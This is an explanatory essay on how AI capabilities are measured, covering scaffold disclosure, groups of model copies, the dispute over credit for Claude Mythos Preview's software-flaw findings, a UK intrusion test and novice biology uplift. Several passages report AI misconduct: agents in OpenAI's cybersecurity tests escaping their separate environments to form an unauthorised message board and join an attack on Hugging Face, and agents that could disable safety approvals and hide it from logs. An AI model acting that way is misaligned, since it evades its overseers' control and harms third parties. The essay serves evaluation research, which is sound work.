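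In Vats and Golev's test, changing the model altered tokens per solved task by no more than 35%. If one model ran in Goose and another in OpenCode with equal token budgets, the result would therefore mostly reflect the difference between Goose and OpenCode. To compare models, a tester has to combine equal budgets with one of the other protocols.

The main objection to equal budgets is that the winner can depend on the size of the budget and the unit it is measured in. Suppose a cheap model solves a task 40% of the time for $1 and an expensive one solves it 70% of the time for $3. The expensive model wins if each gets one try. With $3 each, the cheap model gets three tries and has a 78% chance of at least one success, assuming the tries are independent. The extra tries help only if something, such as a set of automatic tests, can pick out the right answer. Equal token budgets may also differ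 in money, because companies charge different prices per token and their models split the same text into tokens differently.

The way testers count repeated runs can also reverse a result. DeepSeek leads MiniMax in Codex CLI on the average of four runs, but MiniMax leads by 55.6% to 46.7% if a task counts as solved when any of the four runs solved it.

### What to disclose with a score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept comparisons that use either a fixed scaffold or a grid of at least two models and two scaffolds, as long as the tester discloses the scaffold. They propose a "harness card" with seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. The card for the most elaborate scaffold in their three-by-three grid includes a 32,000-token context limit, three attempts at a failed tool call and a check on every output. It has no field for cost or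 the number of runs, which they report separately in the paper.

A card written at publication can go out of date during a single run, because some agents can edit their own tools, instructions or permissions. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, therefore propose also recording the setup at the start and end of a run, and any important changes in between. They want the log kept where the agent can't alter it, since an agent that can switch off a safety approval could also leave that change out of the record.

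Companies may object that a full description would give away their designs. Gertler and colleagues would let them keep source code and private prompts out of the public version. They think pressure to disclose is most likely to come from leaderboards and large buyers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a more lenient format that lets evaluators leave fields blank. More people might use it, but they could easily leave out the scaffold. In *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), Singapore's AI safety institute also calls for shared reporting standards, because results from different deployments are hard to compare.

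Disclosure can't make two scores comparable if they came from different scaffolds, but it lets readers see that they did. Even without a full card, one sentence can name what was tested, its aids, its budget and the number of runs. For two of the models in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' grid, it could read:

GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 were run in the same scaffold, with retries, automatic checks and a limit of 50 steps per task. Averaged over two runs, GLM-5.1 solved 65.5% of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 63.5%. The total cost was $21.39 for GLM-5.1 and $23.05 for GPT-5.4.

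## Can many copies of a model do what no single copy can?

A model's score usually describes one copy working on one task at a time, but a group of copies can outperform a single copy by making more attempts, by voting or by splitting up the work. Of these methods, only the last clearly gives the group an ability that no single copy has.

### More attempts

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each try, and a program can check whether a proof is correct. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

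1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

That is 63% for 100 tries and 99% for 500. The copy that succeeds writes the whole proof itself, so the group produces nothing that a single copy can't. The group is more reliable than a single try, but one copy trying 500 times in a row would be just as reliable. Gai and colleagues' path search likewise needed many calls to a model but only one copy.

The calculation fails if the 1% is an average over unequal tasks. A model that always solves the same one of 100 tasks and never solves the others also averages 1%, but more tries won't help it. Tries can also fail for a shared reason. In *h1* (2026), all 16 runs of an agent on one of Paul Erdős's open math problems timed out in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

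Extra attempts help much less without a checker. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. The best single model got 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. There was no reliable way to pick out the right answer without already knowing it.

### Voting

Voting needs no checker, but it helps only if the copies make different mistakes. In the multiplication example, a majority vote raised accuracy from 60% for each copy to 68% for the five together only because their errors were independent. If their errors always coincided, voting would gain nothing. On yes-or-no questions, voting lowers accuracy when each copy is right less than half the time. For example, five copies that are each right 40% of the time fall to 32% by majority vote.

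*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes *N* attempts are worth when the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3. The paper reports that trying to lower the correlation by telling some copies to start with small cases and others to work backwards didn't help. Using different models may not help much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth about two independent votes.

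When a model reasons before answering, its wrong answers are more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with the same weights, with reasoning mode on and off. On one mathematics test, the chance that two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model matched rose from 30% to 49% with reasoning. But reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could matter. On that test, a vote among eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors made with one sample, in either mode.

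### Dividing the work

A single copy can read only as much text at once as fits in its context window, and it writes at a limited speed. A group can exceed both limits. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) points out that the context window also limits the group, because an agent with a window of *W* tokens can combine at most *W*/*m* reports of *m* tokens each. A window of 200,000 tokens, for example, holds 100 reports of 2,000 tokens. A second layer of combining agents raises the limit to 10,000 reports, but each summary may omit something important.

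A group most clearly has an ability that none of its members has when the evidence is divided among them. Suppose three coins are tossed, three agents each see a different one, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. One agent, or two who compare notes, can only guess, but all three together can always answer correctly. Any of them could have answered alone after seeing all the coins, so each member has the skill but not all the evidence.

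A time limit can also put a task beyond a single copy. In September 2026, OpenAI ran about ten thousand agents for 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth external force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, one copy would need 41 years to write that much. Perhaps a single copy with good notes could eventually have found the proof, but not in 88 hours. A claim about what a group can do should therefore include a time limit.

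### Tasks on which groups do worse

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of group, using nine models and six benchmarks. The agents worked separately in the first kind of group and debated in the second. In the third, a coordinator assigned the work, and the fourth had both a coordinator and direct messages between agents. A group had the same maximum number of steps as a single agent. The table gives average scores.

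| Task | Single agent | Group with coordinator | Best of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read company filings while another follows the news. The Minecraft tasks are hard to divide. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent was doing necessary work.

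The average change across all tasks and groups was −0.3%. Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that groups stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%, though the table has exceptions, such as the small gain on workplace tasks. Matching the number of steps also didn't equalize computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent at matched performance, so part of the gain on financial analysis may come from the extra tokens.

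*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule in about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations. The group consisted of a coordinator, a database agent and an adviser on company policy. It did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and service, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the rule most clearly predicted a benefit, the group lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the group at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

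Yang and Shi acknowledge that this group was poorly designed. The coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and about three-quarters of its orders to change a record weren't carried out exactly as written. The result is good evidence that adding agents can hurt performance, but weaker evidence that a well-designed group would fail at customer service.

Mert Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 types of failure, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). Some came from poorly specified tasks or roles, some from poor coordination between agents, and some from inadequate checking of the result. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that in an earlier version of the study, clearer roles and better orchestration weren't enough to fix the problems. Single agents also ignore instructions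 and skip checks, so only the coordination failures are specific to groups.

### Coordination or more computation?

Anthropic's research feature shows why the two are hard to separate. A lead agent plans a search and sends subagents to work on parts of it in parallel. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, reports that a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. For example, the group could list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed.

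The group also used far more tokens. Learn Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) reports that Anthropic's agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that token use explained about 80% of the differences in performance in internal testing. Anthropic says that such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The group can still be useful, because a single agent may run out of context or time before it can use that many tokens effectively.

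*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) separates the effect of sampling more answers from the effect of communication by comparing a group with a vote among copies that never communicate. In one set of 14 comparisons, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A simple vote on five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time, and after debate the five agents were right 71.5% of the time. Sampling five answers therefore raised accuracy by 7.6 points, and debate then lowered it by 3.1. Without the vote for comparison, the net gain of 4.5 points would have looked like an effect of debate.

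Debate also uses a lot of tokens. A two-round debate among five agents uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers, if each agent reads the others' answers in the second round and answers are as long as the original prompt. Across nine studies, groups scored an average of 4.2 points below baselines that sampled several answers or had a matched budget.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and groups the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require combining several facts. With 100 tokens, debating groups averaged 37% and single agents 29%. With 500, single agents led 39% to 38%, and at every budget above 100, single agents were best or statistically tied for best.

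Their explanation uses a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If an agent's message *M* depends only on its context *C*, the message can't contain more information about the right answer *Y* than the context does:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

An ideal agent that sees everything therefore has no reason to prefer another agent's summary. Real models sometimes overlook relevant facts in a long context, and Tran and Kiela expect groups to catch up with single agents when this happens. The theorem also doesn't account for the computation needed to use information. For example, the number 8,051 contains all the information needed to find its factors, 83 and 97, but finding them still takes computation.

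### Solvers and verifiers

Groups have been most impressive in mathematics, where one copy can look for mistakes in another's proof. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used the same model as solver and verifier on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad:

1. The solver writes a proof and then tries to improve it.
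2. The verifier lists errors and gaps without trying to fix them.
3. The solver revises the proof, and the verifier checks it again.
4. The system accepts a proof only after it passes five checks.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the system solved five of the six problems. When each model instead wrote 32 solutions and selected the best one itself, the models scored between 21% and 38%. The loop clearly beat that form of repeated sampling, but the comparison didn't match the two methods' token budgets. Gemini nearly always used all of its 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft, and it got a new budget for every later step.

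Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, runs the model Gemini Deep Think in a similar loop of generator, verifier and reviser. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia autonomously solved four open questions in a study of 700 Erdős problems. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) reports that Aletheia scored about 46% on PhD-level exercises, while Deep Think alone peaked at about 38%, even with more computation. This suggests that the loop's benefit doesn't come only from using more computation, although Aletheia can also search the web, which may account for some of the gap.

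*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a combinatorics problem on which GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress and three runs of a solver-verifier loop failed. A larger system, Danus, solved it in about five days. Seven GPT-5.5 workers proved small facts, a separate verifier checked each one, and Claude Opus 4.8 assigned the work. The system accumulated 3,157 facts, and the final proof needed 499 of them. Danus appears to have had an ability that no single copy had, although the smaller loop might also have solved the problem if it had been given five days.

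OSVerify, a proof-checking system that Liu describes, provides better evidence for coordination. One agent proposes possible errors and another decides whether each is real. On one benchmark, with the rate of wrongly rejected proofs held to 5% or less, a single judge caught 54.4% of faulty proofs, a vote among 16 judges caught 69.2%, and OSVerify caught 84.7%. OSVerify also beat voting at every matched token budget, so the division of roles itself helped here.

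### What studies of human groups add

Psychologists have also asked whether a group's ability is more than its members' abilities. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, explained about 43% of the variance. This factor was related only weakly to members' individual intelligence, and more closely to how well they read emotions and how evenly they took turns speaking.

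Later studies disagree about this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people in 2017 and found that individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data that year and found little support for a general factor. But Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined data from 1,356 groups in 2021 and found the factor again. The way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

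Groups of copies allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can keep the members identical and change only how they are organised. Kim, Gu and colleagues found little sign that one way of organising them is generally best, though six benchmarks are too few to settle the matter. A coordinator worked best for financial analysis, debate worked best for web research and workplace tasks, and no arrangement worked for Minecraft.

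### When are copies one bearer?

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask instead when a group is itself an agent, with views and goals that it acts on. Their argument starts from a problem with voting. Suppose three copies of a model review a contract dispute, and a seller is liable only if the contract was valid and the seller broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
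|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Copy 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each copy's own answers are consistent. The group can restore consistency by voting only on the first two questions and deducing the answer to the third. It then holds the seller liable, although two of the three copies disagree. List and Pettit conclude that a group that keeps its views consistent can't simply adopt the majority's view on every question, and that this gives it a kind of agency of its own.

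Danus has something similar, a shared record of verified facts. When the system withdraws a fact, it also removes every fact that depends on it. If a worker stops, a new one can continue from the record. It makes sense to treat such a group as one bearer of a capability, because it has a common task and keeps a coherent body of results that no member needs to hold. Ten thousand copies answering unrelated customers have neither, so they share only the model's capability.

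Identical weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Danus combined different models, while *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes agents, including a literature reviewer and a conjecture proposer, that are all GPT-5 with different prompts. Starace's planner, actor and rater were also roles within one scaffold. Separate copies can still be useful in such roles because they receive different information. For example, a verifier given only the finished proof can't be misled by the reasoning that produced it.

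### What a test of one copy can miss

Suppose a tester gives one copy ten tries at a task that it completes 1% of the time. There is a 90% chance that all ten fail, in which case the tester may report that the model can't do the task. But someone who ran 1,000 copies and had a reliable way to check the results would almost certainly find at least one success. To detect this capability, a tester has to make enough tries to estimate small success rates, and find out whether a user could recognise a success.

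Testing copies in isolation also misses what they can do once they communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal cybersecurity tests had exploited a service reachable from their separate test environments and turned it into an unauthorised message board. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board, and that about 700 took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A tester watching only one environment could have missed most of this activity.

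One copy's score can also overstate what a group will do, as it would for the Minecraft tasks. It is safest to test the kind of group that people could actually run, which need not be expensive. Pharos, the successor to Danus, used seven GPT-6 Astra workers to find a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry in about 20 hours, after mathematicians had failed to get one from the model alone. According to Liu, the run used less than two weeks' allowance on a Pro subscription.

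## Did the model or the system find the software flaws?

In April 2026, a public dispute began over whether a model or the system around it deserved the credit for finding flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview but given access only to selected companies and open-source developers because of the model's skill at finding security flaws and building exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, and another in a related system, FreeBSD, for 17.

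The security firm AISLE disagreed about what the findings showed. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, its founder and chief scientist, argued that small, cheap models, many of them free to download, "recovered much of the same analysis". Fort concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", where a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. AISLE sells a system that can use different companies' models to find and fix flaws, so it would probably lose business if customers believed that only Anthropic's model could do this work. Anthropic sells the model, so it had an interest in the opposite conclusion.

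### What AISLE tested

Fort gave eight models only the function (a short section of a program) that contained the FreeBSD flaw, along with an explanation of the function's role. Each model had to look for security problems in a single reply, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its weights for each token.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder, even though the prompt included a hint. GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully and Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had recognised the FreeBSD flaw, called the OpenBSD code robust.

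Critics objected that isolating the code was most of the task, and that AISLE had already done it for the models. In the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared the models' task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Fort had acknowledged that the results were an upper limit on how well the models would do in an unaided search, but argued that a good scaffold would isolate the code for them. The first test couldn't show this, because AISLE knew from Anthropic's announcement where to look.

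The work has at least four parts. The table shows who or what did each part in Anthropic's search, AISLE's first test and a scanner AISLE built soon afterwards.

| Part of the work | Anthropic's search | AISLE's first test | AISLE's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the place | Staff chose the program, and the model ranked its files | AISLE chose the function | The scaffold went through every file |
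| Recognising the flaw | Mythos Preview | Small models, sometimes with hints | Small models, with advice on common flaws |
| Confirming it | The model ran the program, and people checked the most serious reports | Not part of the test | Small models rechecked reports, then people and stronger AI checked the top 30 to 40 |
| Building on it | Mythos Preview, sometimes with people's help | Models described an exploit but didn't build one | Not part of the scanner |

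### Finding the place

Anthropic used a simple scaffold. Mythos Preview first rated every file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a security flaw. The scaffold then started separate copies of the model on different files, beginning with the highest rated. Each copy had the program and its source code on an isolated computer, with a short prompt asking it to find a flaw. The scaffold therefore relied on the model's judgement about where to look. Anthropic also paid for many attempts, including about a thousand runs on OpenBSD that cost just under $20,000.

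Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much it matters which part of the code a model is given. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole file and then only the function with the flaw, with eight tries each. Given the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding twice, and the other four models never did. Given only the function, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 explained part of how the flaw worked in every try. Opus missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight tries with the whole file, but identified at least two of the flaw's three components in all eight tries with only the function.

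This supports the critics' claim that AISLE had removed a hard part of the task. It doesn't show that Mythos Preview is unusually good at that part, because Semgrep didn't test that model. Eight tries is also far fewer than Anthropic's thousand runs, although those covered many files.

AISLE's scanner searches every file, so the model doesn't have to choose where to look. In Fort's *System Over Model*, a cheap model describes each file, searches it for flaws and rechecks what it finds. Fort ran the scanner with GPT-5.4-nano on about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD. It found real, unfixed bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. GPT-5.4-nano also found Anthropic's showcase flaw in two of three runs on the file containing it. These runs, a scan of OpenBSD and tests of other models cost under $100 in total. A scaffold can therefore partly replace a model's judgement about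 where to look, but it then has many more reports to sort through.

It is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models at finding flaws. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits, so some of the increase may have come from more searching. In curl, a data-transfer program whose developers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw.

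Fort reports in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* that AISLE and Anthropic each found three of the eight flaws that FreeBSD announced that April. The counts are small. An AISLE researcher found the company's three flaws using its system, so the tally compares two combinations of people, scaffolds and models.

### Recognising the flaw

A scanner must also recognise when code is safe. After Fort published the first results, a reader gave GPT-OSS-20b the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original, but also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected version.

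A program that always answered "unsafe" would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the original. The models did better than that because they generally explained the actual mistake. But a false-alarm rate of two-thirds would make them nearly useless for searching a large program by themselves. Suppose 10 of 10,000 functions contain a flaw. A model that caught all ten and raised false alarms on two-thirds of the rest would produce 6,670 reports, and only one in 667 would be real. In practice there would probably be fewer false alarms, since ordinary code looks much less like a flawed function than a corrected one does.

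The model matters for this part, but no model was best throughout. Of the six models, only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time on both versions of the FreeBSD function. But in another of Fort's tests, it misclassified harmless code as dangerous, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20b classified it correctly. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos ranked 15th of 17 setups by the share of known flaws of one type that it found. That ranking is only rough evidence, because Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method and also had it look for many other types of flaw.

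### Confirming it

Rechecking can remove many false alarms without changing the model. GPT-OSS-20b had raised a false alarm about the corrected FreeBSD code in all three of Fort's earlier runs, but raised none in three runs inside the scanner. It also missed the real flaw once inside the scanner, which it hadn't done before. The scanner gave it the whole file instead of one function, so the extra checks may not have caused the miss.

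That comparison counted only reports about one flaw. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar examined everything the scanner reported in about 50 FreeBSD files. With Gemma-4-31b, 30 reports passed the scanner's checks, but only one described a real defect, and it was not the showcase flaw. The model dismissed the showcase flaw in that run but found it in all 17 repeats.

clearbluejar, who teaches a course on these methods, then added a stage in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. That cut the 30 reports to five. The showcase flaw wasn't among the 30, so clearbluejar tested it separately, and the new stage kept it five times out of five. The improvement came from the scaffold, although someone still had to check the remaining reports by hand.

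Anthropic's scaffold let Mythos Preview run the program to check suspected flaws, and a separate tool reliably detected the memory errors that made up most of the findings. People checked the most serious reports before Anthropic passed them on. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic had collected reports of 23,019 possible flaws in 281 projects by 22 May. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and judged 90.8% of them to be real. The rate for the rest could be lower if the firms received the most convincing reports first.

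Even so, Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models. It attributes this partly to the model's skill at building exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

### Building on it

The evidence for crediting the model is strongest for building exploits, because Anthropic repeated the same experiment with different models. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs. Mythos Preview took full control of ten targets, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 took full control of none.

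People still contributed in some cases. For example, Carlini and colleagues worked with Mythos Preview to make some of its browser exploits more serious. But Epoch AI reviewed about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend.

Fort accepts that building exploits may depend more on having a leading model, but considers it less important for defenders, who mainly need to find and fix flaws. However, exploit building was central to Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. AISLE's results are therefore good evidence that finding flaws doesn't require a model like Mythos Preview, but only weak evidence against restricting access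 to it.

### A network with no planted weakness

A later test covered a whole attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that three OpenAI models had to break into without human help. The institute had deliberately left a way through an easier simulation, which Mythos Preview had completed in April, but left none through Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives these results.

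| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence about the models, because all three faced the same network. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The two Astra models were very reliable under these conditions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of winning 12 out of 12 independent runs. Both Astra models built or repaired their own tools, so they supplied some of what a scaffold might otherwise have provided.

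The test is also limited as evidence about real attacks because the institute switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The result therefore concerns what the weights can do, not what a member of the public could get from the released product. Testing without safeguards fits OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which OpenAI defines by what "a model" can do. One way a model can reach the threshold is by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The institute thinks its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical.

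A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. If all three models had the same extra access, it can't explain why only the Astra models succeeded. But it makes the result weak evidence that the Astra models could have broken in from outside.

The network also had automatic defences but no security staff watching for intruders, so the test didn't measure whether the models could avoid being caught. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that this matters, because GPT-6 Astra was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but scored about the same on evading detection (52% against 51%). Irregular also saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. The extra access may explain part of the difference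 from the institute's result, but the targets' defences may also have differed. The next version of Zero Energy will test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that begin with a foothold, which should help show how much the Astra models' success depended on where they started.

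## Whose capability is measured when AI helps a novice?

OpenAI's Astra models broke into Zero Energy without human help, but many warnings about AI concern people who would do the work themselves and ask a model for advice. Researchers measure that help as uplift, the difference between how well people do a task with the AI and how well similar people do it with a stated alternative. Uplift is therefore not a capability of anything, and its size depends on the people and the alternative as well as on the model.

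### Four blanks to fill

A complete uplift claim specifies these people, this AI, this task and this alternative. If *p*ᴬ is the share of people who succeed with the AI and *p*⁰ the share who succeed with the alternative, uplift is either a difference or a ratio:

*p*ᴬ − *p*⁰ or *p*ᴬ / *p*⁰.

The table uses invented numbers for one model and one task. It assumes that people who have the AI would gain nothing more from the better search or the older model.

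| People | Alternative | Succeed with alternative | Succeed with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Ordinary web search | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 4.0 |
| Experts | Ordinary web search | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 1.0 |
| Novices | Search that finds the right manual | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Novices | An older AI model | 35% | 40% | 5 points | 1.1 |

The same model gives novices fourfold uplift and experts none. Its uplift to novices also shrinks, and can disappear, when the alternative to using it improves, even though the model hasn't changed and novices do exactly as well with it as before.

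The ratio and the difference can also give different impressions. A rise from 1% to 4% is fourfold, like the rise from 10% to 40%, but among 1,000 people it means 30 more successes instead of 300.

How much AI helps depends partly on the person using it, as an experiment outside biology shows. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 673 German IT apprentices access to AI. On tasks beyond their training, AI raised the apprentices' performance by 26 to 31 percentage points. The gains tended to be larger on the tasks they did worst on without AI, and among apprentices who knew more about AI. A novice may therefore have more room to improve than an expert, but be less skilled at getting help from the model.

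### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone received goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions for the experiments.

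The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together, these tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI seriously hindering people or helping them considerably. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

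Most forecasters had also expected more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. The median predictions were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' predictions were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

The cell culture result is more informative because more people succeeded at that task. The success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. If AI made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time (*P* = 0.059), just above the usual 5% threshold. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. That comparison excludes people who dropped out, and Hong and colleagues tested several tasks, so it is suggestive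 rather than conclusive.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance of any benefit. A modest benefit is therefore likely but unproven, and a very large one is unlikely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise treats the trial as giving some confidence that there was no large effect.

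### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Some people took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily get from text. If they're right, even perfect advice might not have helped much.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that the advice was often wrong. One step of the DNA task was choosing the right materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials requested the right ones. But many had asked for several options and later used the wrong ones. Laboratory notebooks showed that, in their last attempt, only 29 made choices that could have worked, and 12 succeeded.

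The success rate at the hands-on stage was 41% among the 29 people who reached it with the right choices, but it would have been 21% if 56 people had done so. The 41% may overstate novices' manual skills, because people who chose well may also have been better at the rest of the task. It also describes only the group with AI, so it isn't an estimate of uplift. Still, it suggests that some of what looked like clumsiness was due to poor advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written prompts better.

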